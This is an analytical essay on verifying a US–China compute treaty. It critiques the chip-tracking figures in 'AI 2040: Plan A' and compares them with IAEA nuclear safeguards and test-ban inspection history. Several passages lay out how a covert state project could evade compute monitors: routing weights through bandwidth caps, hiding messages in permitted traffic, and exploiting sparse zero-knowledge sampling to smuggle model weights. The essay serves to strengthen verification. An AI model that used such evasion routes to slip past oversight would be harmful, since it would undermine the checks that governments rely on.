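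Nuclear test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, as an article in War on the Rocks recounts. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections that might have settled doubtful cases also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise omit the activities that produce the most ambiguous alarms, and its detection figures would improve because they covered fewer activities.

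### Working through one path

These adjustments can greatly reduce an apparently strong figure. For example, a path might have two checks that each have a 70% chance of detecting a violation within a year. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 91%. A correlation of 0.5 between them lowers this to 80.5%. If the violation takes only six months and the risk of detection is constant over time, the chance of an alarm before it ends is about 56%. If investigators then confirm 90% of real alarms in time, the chance of a confirmed finding before the violation is complete is about 50%. If this is the violator's best path, the figure for the whole regime is also about 50%, even if every other path has a 99% chance of detection.

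## The tracked share of chips in AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China limit AI together and inspect each other's data centers. The team recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), credits the plan with "98.5% chip tracking" at audited sites. Several other percentages circulating about Plan A measure different things.

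### Where the 98.5% comes from

The summary's only source is the essay *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a co-author and presents the essay as personal opinion. Alexander reports that the team estimates it could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and cites a supplement on covert projects for the method. By the end of the same passage, he has turned this estimate into an assurance that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at monitored sites.

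The supplement instead estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The upper end of the range leaves 98.6% of the world's compute outside the covert project, so Alexander's 98.5% is probably a rounded or earlier version of that limit.

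If the interval leaves equal probability on either side, the team sees a 10% chance that China could divert more than 1.4% of the world's compute, and would be about 90% sure that at least 98.6% stays out of a Chinese covert project. This is a forecast about a deal that might start around 2030, and no inspector has sampled any chips to test it. The 98.6% could also include compute that is lost, broken or hidden by someone other than China.

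Two other figures are easy to confuse with these. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that a state could declare. This figure describes where the chips are, and a state could still leave one of those data centers off its declaration. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes the plan as aiming for "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". That must refer to declared compute, and reaching that confidence with perfect checks would take 9,206 clean random samples.

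| Figure | What it is a share of | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Existing chips that the parties could locate | Alexander's account of the team's estimate |
| 0.1–1.4% | World compute that China could divert before the deal | Forecasters' 80% interval |
| About 99% | Compute in large, declarable data centers | Description of where chips are |
| 99.9%, with 99.99% confidence | Compute verified, apparently at declared sites | Standard for the checks |

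### How the plan would find the chips

Under Plan A, the two governments would first take joint control of new chips. They would order the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and would post auditors in the factories. They would also locate every existing chip. Old and new chips would then go to licensed data centers, called whitesites, that each side's auditors could enter. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data center would cost a further 0.1–1%.

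The tracked share depends mostly on finding existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* treats this as only slightly harder than controlling new ones, because most chips are in enormous data centers and customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Epoch AI has used public evidence to trace 78% of the world's AI compute to its owners, but only 15% to particular buildings. Governments with access to company records would locate more.

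We can check the estimate against data on smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3.3% of the 20.2 million then in the world, more than twice the upper end of Plan A's interval. But the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, according to a reply from the AI Futures Project, and 660,000 is only 0.33% of that. The smuggled chips would therefore be well within the interval even if none had been found.

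Some of the inputs are data, such as past chip sales and known smuggling cases, although even these need considerable estimation. The size of the stock in 2029 is a projection. The rest are judgments about how competent each government would be, how much China could divert in a year, and which evidence would count as unambiguous. The one-year head start is also an assumption, and a state that saw negotiations coming could begin earlier. AI 2040: Plan A describes its modelling of covert projects as a current best guess with substantial uncertainty, and says that further work could improve it significantly.

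Better monitoring inside data centers would not remove this uncertainty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way for rivals to check declared work without trusting each other's processors, but it assumes reliable chip tracking and leaves it out of scope.

### The world's chips or China's?

The supplement's interval is a share of the world's compute, but Alexander's assurance is about China's compute. Bogaart and colleagues found that about 10% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. If China still has 10% when the deal begins, including hidden compute, then each 1% of world compute it diverts is 10% of its own compute. The next table uses the supplement's interval and varies only China's share of the total.

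| China's share of world compute | Share of China's compute hidden | Tracked share at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2–28% | 72% |
| 10% | 1–14% | 86% |
| 20% | 0.5–7% | 93% |

With a 10% share, inspectors could see 98.5% of China's compute only if China hid no more than 0.15% of the world's, which is near the most optimistic end of the interval. The essay's step from the world's chips to China's therefore doesn't follow from the supplement's numbers. The step would be closer to correct for the United States, where about 72% of the compute has gone, because 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 2% of American compute. But the supplement's interval is for a Chinese effort, and an American effort would have different opportunities.

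In absolute terms, 0.1–1.4% of 200 million is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The team's median was 1.5 million, or 0.75% of that stock.

### What a covert project could do

According to *Introducing Plan A*, a state that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The size of the covert project depends heavily on which total the percentage refers to. If China had 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% of its stock would be 300,000, while 1.5% of the world's stock would be 3 million.

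In the branch where China cheats, AI 2040: Plan A assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated that this project would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in about 2044. In the branch with no deal, open competition reaches it in 2031, about a year after the pause would have taken full effect. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do a year's work. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress. Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in early 2029, about 200 times as many as the covert project would have.

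If progress were simply proportional to compute, a year of work would take the covert project 200 years. The authors' much shorter time must therefore allow for gains that need less compute, such as algorithms copied from others. One can get a rough idea of how much the 500,000 matters by fitting a curve through two points: one year of work with 100 million H100-equivalents, and ten years with 500,000. If speed rises as a power of compute, the time in years with *H* hidden H100-equivalents is

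$$T=\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{H}\right)^{0.435}$$

If hidden compute is 1.5 million, the team's median, instead of 500,000, *T* falls from ten years to about six. At 2.8 million, *T* is a little under five years, and at 200,000 it is about fifteen. The curve is far cruder than the team's model and ignores any change in the hidden stock over time. Still, these results suggest that "more than a decade" is fairly optimistic given the team's own range for hidden compute.

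Published research could shorten the time further. Plan A would make AI companies publish their algorithms, which a covert project could read, while keeping the trained models private. To limit this risk, AI 2040: Plan A proposes that AI advance mainly through more compute, which a covert project can't copy, and that regulators hold back new algorithms. It also predicts that companies will spend less on research that competitors will see at once. Another participant in the launch discussion reports that one of the paper's authors has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

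A more radical worry is that someone could find a vastly more efficient kind of AI. One critic estimates that a human brain needs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform at least 1.5 million times as many. The team replies that sudden leaps in design made with far less compute than usual seem to have been rare. That is a reasonable starting point, but the record comes from a period when developers could buy more chips, and a covert project would have unusually strong reasons to look for designs that need fewer.

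The cheating branch also assumes that the parties can catch China only while it is diverting chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they would very likely detect a project of this size later, although it is less sure of this. By 2040 it expects to be very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to improved technology such as lie detectors and AI systems that can check private data without revealing it. That confidence depends partly on technology that may not arrive. In the same discussion, one author puts the chance of good lie detectors at about two in three if AI stops at the level of top human experts, as it does for years in the plan.

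None of these numbers includes the probability that China would try. One commenter argued that the fear that led two governments to sign such a deal would also keep them from breaking it. Another replied that, whatever limit they had agreed on, each government could still gain power by secretly building a slightly stronger AI than the other's.

### Open questions about the monitored chips

Monitored chips can also add to a covert effort if the checks on them are weak. A detailed outside assessment of Plan A's compute verification took the most favourable hidden share, 0.1%, as its benchmark. It aimed to slow forbidden training on monitored chips by a factor of 1,000, because beyond that point the hidden chips would contribute more to a covert effort than the monitored ones.

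Suppose China has 20 million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5 million. If the checks slow training only tenfold, the 18.5 million monitored H100-equivalents could still do as much forbidden training as 1.85 million unmonitored ones, which is more than the hidden stock. With a thousandfold slowdown, they could do only as much as 18,500. This assumes that China could devote all its monitored chips to the violation, which would be hard to conceal.

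Like other proposals, the plan would limit the traffic between racks of chips. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need about a day to send one full update of a model with a trillion weights. Developers already have methods that compress the updates and send them less often, and the assessment estimates that these could cut the slowdown to about tenfold. But the estimate extrapolates from a model with 72 billion weights trained as 20 parallel copies, and a frontier data center would need thousands of copies. Experiments on AI hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that bandwidth limits can separate training from inference, but they don't show how far determined engineers could adapt.

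One of the plan's authors replied to the assessment point by point and raised a further difficulty. If a forbidden run were split between hidden and monitored chips, the hidden cluster would need to send new weights back into the monitored racks. Services that take in video need a lot of incoming bandwidth, so the parties would have trouble capping it tightly.

Regular memory wipes, another proposed safeguard, are still too slow. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The author was surprised by the result and promised to look into it. He or she suggested keeping storage drives outside the racks, which would avoid leaving that storage unwiped and might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

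Replaying recorded work, which other proposals also discuss, raises the problem of what to compare it with. The assessment pointed out that a training program can replay perfectly, so a match doesn't show that the work was permitted. The author replied that the plan would allow only programs and model weights on a list. This answers the objection if both sides accept the list, but someone still has to inspect each new entry.

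Replay on the verifier's own computers could also expose trade secrets and users' conversations. The plan's author agreed but noted that Plan A makes most algorithms public anyway. Replay on the prover's computers leaks nothing, but the verifier can't read the program. One proposed solution is to limit the data and compute that each replayed job may use. A co-author of that proposal says a large training run would exceed the limits at least a millionfold. The plan's author thought the approach was promising but wondered how the verifier would confirm that the prover was using a listed model.

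Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the choice between secrecy and inspection, because they can show cryptographically that a computation followed the rules while keeping the model's weights hidden. In the assessor's small experiments, producing a proof took over a million times as much compute as the original work. A data center that set aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs could therefore prove about one token in a billion. A cheater could expect to produce around a billion false tokens before a random challenge caught one, and could use them to smuggle out tens of terabytes. The assessor was fairly relaxed about this, but at one byte per weight, that is enough for dozens of copies of a model with a trillion weights.

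The plan's author admitted overlooking how much random sampling reduces the computation needed. But experts had told the author that each proof might have to cover all the earlier text in a conversation, which could multiply the computation by another factor of 10,000. The assessor doubted that this was necessary, and the two did not resolve the point.

Hidden messages are a problem for all of these methods. A commenter on the launch post noted that, by the plan's own account, a defector could conduct research by hiding messages in permitted traffic. The commenter asked for measured limits on how much information could pass this way, to match the figures for verified compute. The author who answered the assessment agreed that the size of such channels deserves to be its own open question and suggested memory wipes as a second line of defence.

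### Whether governments would act on the evidence

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a plan can't stipulate the political change it depends on. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives its plan only a 3–15% chance of happening, and a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The authors reply that they are recommending a policy, and that low odds are no reason to stop pressing governments to adopt it. That is a fair defence of writing the plan, but the 48% still matters for the coverage claim, because inspectors can track chips only while both governments let them in. If a covert project needs a decade, the deal has nearly even odds of breaking down or being badly weakened before the project finishes.

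The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make compute visible but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next. The scenario partly anticipates this objection in an episode where companies discover how to make AI learn on the job. The advance is valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before release and help any covert project. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the discovery and debate it openly. This openness makes it harder for one company to settle the matter alone, but it doesn't determine who has the final word when the two governments disagree.

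Another critic adds that the officials in charge can explain away even clear evidence. Plan A's best answer is its hope for trustworthy AI advisers. *Introducing Plan A* imagines voters, politicians and the media using them to forecast the results of a policy. Such advisers would make a bad excuse more embarrassing, but a president who wanted to save the deal could ignore them.

This affects the 0.1–1.4% estimate, which counts only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If American officials accepted only direct proof, such as a photograph of the server room, China could divert more before they considered the evidence unambiguous. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which findings count as unambiguous evidence, such as a refused visit or a shipment that cannot be matched to any declared site. Forecasters could then estimate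 how much a state could divert without producing any of those findings.

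## How nuclear safeguards set detection probabilities

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with goals that governments agreed on in advance. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Baker. These states report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the reports. The agency calls these checks safeguards. For each kind of material, it has fixed how large a loss matters and how soon inspectors should notice it, and it chooses a detection probability for each check. These probabilities are sound for sealed containers on a list. They are much less reliable for plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder, and they don't apply to sites that a state keeps secret.

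### The amount, the time and the probability

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It corresponds to the significant violation in a compute treaty. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, noted in *Physics and Society* (1990) that 8 kg of plutonium was a cautious figure for a simple weapon, but that a more advanced one might need only 2–3 kg.

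The time allowed for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs to do this. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding detection goals.

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
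|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A well-prepared state that took plutonium metal could therefore finish the weapon's parts before the month ended, but it would still have to assemble them.

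The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and generally sets the false alarm rate at a small value such as 1%. In the 1970s, an advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90–95% with a false alarm rate below 5%. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) compares this guideline with actual performance. Physics does not dictate the choice of 90%, and *Verification of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty* (Schaper, 1999) ties the choice to trust, since parties that trust each other more can tolerate a lower detection probability.

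### One inspection, worked through

Suppose a store holds 500 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a state has to empty four of them. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

rounded up. *N* is the number of cans, *D* is the number that the state would have to empty, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. This is a close approximation to the exact formula for sampling without repeats. For a 90% chance of detection, *n* is 500 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/4</sup>) = 218.8, or 219 cans. A 50% chance takes 80 cans and a 20% chance takes 28.

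The inspectors have to check 44% of the store, whereas checking 230 of 1 million chips was enough in the earlier example because 10,000 of the million were in violation. Only four of the cans are. Chip inspectors keep this advantage as long as a significant violation needs thousands of chips.

A state could also take a little plutonium from many cans. The same formula then gives smaller samples, but the inspectors need better measurements.

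| How the state removes 8 kg | Cans affected | Cans to check for 90% | What the measurement must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg from each of 4 cans | 4 | 219 | An empty can |
| 1 kg from each of 8 cans | 8 | 126 | A half-empty can |
| 16 grams from every can | 500 | 3 | A loss of 0.8% |

Because inspectors don't know which method a state would use, they combine quick measurements of many cans with precise laboratory analysis of a few. They can then seal the cans, so on the next visit they only have to check most of the seals.

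As with chips, imperfect measurements lower the detection probability. If a measurement identifies a bad can only 80% of the time, checking 219 cans gives about an 82% chance of detecting at least one of four bad ones.

### Material that inspectors cannot count

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Much of the plutonium is then in tanks and pipes, so the operator keeps a material balance:

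$$\text{MUF}=P_B+X-Y-P_E$$

*P*<sub>B</sub> is the measured stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *P*<sub>E</sub> is the measured stock at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end, its MUF is 10 kg.

In a store of sealed items, any material unaccounted for (MUF) other than zero indicates a problem. In a processing plant, the IAEA expects some MUF even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has an error. Plutonium also sticks to equipment and ends up in waste that is hard to measure. MUF can even be negative, when the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

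A state can use measurement uncertainty to hide a diversion. If it removes plutonium from a container and leaves the old amount in the records, inspectors can discover the difference by measuring the container again. But it can also record the lower amount truthfully and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. Inspectors who remeasure a random sample of containers would then find no false records.

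Taking more measurements reduces only random errors. Suppose inspectors measure all 500 cans in the store, with a typical error of 20 grams, or 1%, per can. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 450 grams. If the instrument reads 1% too high every time, the total is 10 kg too high, which is more than a significant quantity.

### Losing a bomb's worth within the error

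Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, calculated in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that an uncertainty of 1% is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Let *σ* be the standard error of the annual balance. If errors are normally distributed, an alarm threshold of 1.645*σ* gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The probability that a loss of *M* kilograms raises the alarm is

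$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}-1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a detection probability of 95%, *M* has to be 3.29*σ*.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Alarm probability, 1% error (80 kg) | Alarm probability, 0.3% error (24 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 9% |
| 40 kg | 13% | 51% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 95% |
| 160 kg | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 263 kg | 95% | Over 99.9% |

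If the standard error is 1% of the year's throughput, losing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, triggers an alarm barely more often than losing none. Detecting that loss with 95% probability would require a standard error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput.

Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Lyman reports that Miller calculated that a loss at Rokkasho would have to exceed 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95% confident it was not a measurement error. This is slightly below the 263 kg in the table and implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

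In Physics and Society the same year, Lovett agreed that existing safeguards for reprocessing were not effective but thought they could be. Better measurements might reduce the error to about 0.3%, which would lower the detectable loss to about 75 kg. Operators could also estimate the plutonium in their tanks every few days and draw up 40 to 50 balances a year. Lovett cited an estimate that frequent balances could detect a loss of 18 kg within a week or 24 kg over a year, even with a 1% error. With a 0.3% error, Lovett thought a loss of 8 kg could be detected, but conceded that the extrapolation wasn't strictly correct.

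Frequent balances work best against a sudden theft. In a week the plant handles about 160 kg, so a 1% error is only 1.6 kg. But a patient state could take 160 grams a week for 50 weeks, which is a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors can use statistical tests to look for a change in the trend of MUF, but a diversion that began when the plant opened might look like the plant's normal behaviour.

Lyman adds that emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances have to rely on less precise measurements of material still in process. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was 1% in 1990 and still 1% in 2001. The agency has since introduced frequent balances at four large Japanese plants where, according to the symposium abstract *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), standard accounting could not give high confidence in timely detection.

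Inspectors also use seals, cameras and random visits at short notice. *Data*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, acknowledges that the Japanese government stresses its use of other safeguards besides material balances. These measures probably raise the chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg well above 6%, but the material balance can't show by how much.

### What happened at real plants

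At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring such deposits had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity (8 kg). Kuperman and colleagues report that the operator spent $100 million removing and cleaning old equipment and installing replacements. By November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

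Over its lifetime, a reprocessing plant at the same site had received an estimated 206 kg more plutonium than was measured after separation. In 2003 Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution before anyone found the leak in 2005. The accounting staff were the first to notice that something was wrong, eight months after the leak began. The safeguards goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg within one month.

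These cases, none of which is evidence of theft, show how long an honest operator can take to explain a discrepancy, even with advanced equipment and no reason to obstruct inspectors.

For a time, the IAEA judged large plants by what their accounting could detect instead of by the 8 kg goal. This relaxed standard was about 250 kg for a plant of Rokkasho's size. Lovett reported in Physics and Society that the agency also revised its inspection criteria each year and lowered its definition of effectiveness when budgets fell, while still calling safeguards effective in its annual reports. A compute agency could also relax its standards, so a claim that inspectors met their target should include the target.

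### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared sites while pursuing nuclear weapons at secret ones, and Baker writes that it nearly succeeded. The IAEA investigated the secret sites after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, using special powers from the UN Security Council. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but cancelled the plan after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. A 90% detection probability at the declared sites could therefore have been correct without giving any warning of the weapons program.

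Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Safeguards may have deterred states from trying, or states may have chosen routes where safeguards were weaker, as Iraq did. This record can't confirm a detection rate because it includes no known diversion attempts that inspectors could have detected.

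In 1993 the IAEA began a program to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The program led in 1997 to a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a state reports on all its nuclear activities, from mining to waste, and gives inspectors access to suspicious sites at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify uranium or plutonium in particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across.

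Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker counts four states where the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear facilities by 2023. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception because of the war. Nearly all of this experience comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so it may understate what the IAEA can achieve with the protocol's newer powers. But according to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that those powers were not enough to guarantee the discovery of every secret activity.

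### Conclusions without a percentage

The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole. Analysts list the technically plausible paths by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. They then set targets for detecting steps along each path. These targets may include a detection probability for one significant quantity within a certain time. Six factors shape the plan, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's past experience there.

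These targets do not give a probability that the state is complying. If the IAEA has evaluated all its information and found nothing that it judges to be a concern, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. The IAEA says that its aim is credible assurance, that absolute assurance is impossible, and that deterrence is essentially non-quantifiable.

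The wording of a conclusion depends on what inspectors were allowed to check. For India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular items, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that those items had remained in peaceful activities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. In 2012, the IAEA said it could verify Iran's declared material but could not give credible assurance that there was no undeclared material, a difference that a single percentage would have hidden.

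The judgment about secret sites also affects the numbers at declared ones. In states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA may reduce some inspections, and longer detection times may be acceptable, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The reasoning is that diverted material would be of little use without a secret facility to process it. In the store with 500 cans, lowering the detection probability from 90% to 50% would mean 139 fewer checks. Kuperman and colleagues object that this reasoning relies on finding every secret facility and on nobody processing the material in another country. If the judgment is wrong, a state with a hidden facility would also have a better chance of diverting material to it undetected.

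### Nuclear material and chips compared

Chips can be counted individually, like sealed cans, whereas plutonium in solution has to be measured, which introduces error. If a data center lists 10,000 chips and has 9,999 in its racks, one is missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference. Most of the accounting problems at Rokkasho therefore do not arise when counting declared chips.

When a verifier checks what the chips were doing, some work will remain unexplained even at an honest site. Suppose a prover has 1 million chips and the estimate of their total work has a standard error of 1%. By the plutonium formula, the smallest diversion the verifier could detect with 95% probability is the work of 32,900 chips. To detect the work of 5,000 chips with the same probability, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.15%.

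A prover could also use each of its million chips for forbidden work 1% of the time, much like taking 16 grams from every can. Any chip inspectors chose would be in violation, but they would need a test sensitive enough to detect it.

Plutonium has no serial number, so one plant can lend it to another during an inspection. To prevent this, the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. Reliable serial numbers on chips would make such borrowing easy to spot. But inspectors can distinguish plutonium from a harmless substitute by measuring its radiation, whereas they may need a cryptographic test to confirm that a chip is genuine. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, while a forbidden training run leaves no such residue, so a verifier depends on records made at the time.

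Plutonium that disappeared in 1990 could still be used in a weapon today, while AI chips probably last three to six years. A compute verifier can therefore worry less about old gaps in its records. Baker suggests storing discarded chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction.

Better algorithms can offset this advantage. The 8 kg goal for plutonium has been in use since the late 1970s, but Baker notes that a limit on compute would ideally change as algorithms improve. Suppose the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run halves every year. If half of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips fails within four years, the remaining 5,000 can do what would have taken 80,000 at the start. Inspectors would also have to double their sample of the declared stock every year, even if that stock stayed the same size.

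The closest nuclear counterpart to a data center is a centrifuge plant, which can switch from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium without anything leaving the building. Inspectors therefore need to check how the plant is used as well as what it holds. D. W. Swindle's article in Physics and Society describes a method that six countries and two inspection agencies agreed on in the early 1980s. Inspectors would make four to twelve unannounced visits a year and enter the centrifuge halls within two hours, which would probably be too soon for an operator to remove all the evidence. Their instruments would show only whether the gas contained more than 20% uranium-235.

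There is no equally simple measurement for a chip, because permitted and forbidden training use the same kinds of operation. An operator could also stop a program and delete its data in far less than two hours. Unannounced visits would therefore add little to checks on how chips are used unless tamper-proof records already existed.

As capacity grows, inspectors have less time to detect a violation, whether in uranium enrichment or AI training. In 2012, analysts estimated that Iran would need at least two months to make enough uranium for a weapon, and inspectors visited about every two weeks. With twelve times as many centrifuges, Iran could have made it in two weeks, according to an estimate cited by Kuperman and colleagues. Similarly, a training run that takes 5,000 chips 90 days would take 50,000 chips about nine days if the work could be divided perfectly. A treaty that set monthly inspections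 for the smaller stock of chips would need more frequent ones for the larger stock.

### Baker's comparison of inspection burdens

Baker asked whether inspecting AI chips would be much more burdensome than the inspections of nuclear material that governments already accept. Baker compared the two on three measures and treated anything less than ten times the nuclear burden as roughly similar.

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
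|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | About 2,900 | Visits to 100–1,000 large data centers, plus chip factories |
| Items examined per year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000–580,000 chips |
| Share of world output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

Some of the figures in the IAEA's column are estimates. Baker arrived at 140,000 items by assuming that inspectors check 80% of 700 facilities and examine an average of 250 items at each. The 0.002% figure is based on the assumption that inspections stop a nuclear facility for two days a year, in an industry with sales of 0.4% of world output.

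The number of chips to examine comes from Baker's sampling estimate, which assumes 2.5 billion chips worldwide and one round of inspections a year. With the much smaller stock at the end of 2025, even monthly rounds designed to detect a violation of 10,000 chips would take only about 56,000 examinations a year, a third of the IAEA's total.

Baker also compared the number of items with the size of the world economy and argued that the burden would not grow faster. At 2.5 billion chips costing at least $1,000 each, spending on chips would already equal the world's spending on research and development, so doubling the number again would require a much larger economy. That argument doesn't apply to today's smaller stock, which can more than double in a year while the economy grows by a few percent, so for now the burden is rising relative to the economy, though from a very low level.

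To estimate the output lost to interruptions, Baker assumed that AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy and that examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day. Inspectors looking for a violation of 10,000 chips would examine about 0.023% of all chips, so the loss would be 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006% of annual world output. Detecting a violation of 1,000 chips would require ten times as many examinations and raise the loss to 0.06%, about 30 times the nuclear figure. If AI chips produced only 1% of world output, each loss would be a hundredth as large.

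These costs cover only the examination of declared chips, not the computing needed to replay recorded work, the search for hidden data centers, or any interruption to chip factories. They also depend on inspectors being able to check a chip without learning the owner's secrets, which Baker says would take considerable research.

The number of sites could be a bigger problem than the number of chips. The IAEA now carries out 2,900 inspections a year, enough to visit each of a thousand large data centers twice. But if a treaty covered all of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that could hold at least 100 H100-equivalents, visiting each one once a year would take roughly three to ten times as many inspections.

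## How much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate

The IAEA could base its 8 kg goal for plutonium on the amount needed for a bomb. Most arms control treaties have no such benchmark, so governments have to decide how much cheating would matter and how likely they must be to catch it. Records of past negotiations show that officials used statistics to argue about both questions but did not settle them that way.

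### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, American and Soviet experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground nuclear tests down to five kilotons, according to the National Security Archive. Because sensors could not always tell such tests from earthquakes, the two governments then argued for years about the number of on-site inspections. In 1960, the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union suggested three, according to TIME. By February 1963, the United States had lowered its number to seven, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. That July, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the treaty signed in August did not cover underground tests.

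American officials could calculate how likely a quota of inspections was to uncover a violation. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* lists four probabilities set out by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara: that sensors detect a test, that the verifier distinguishes it from other events, that the inspected area includes the test site, and that inspectors find evidence there. Using data from a Pentagon paper, Smith put the chance of discovering a violation at 1% with five inspections a year under fairly conservative assumptions, and at 3% with six inspections under fairly liberal ones.

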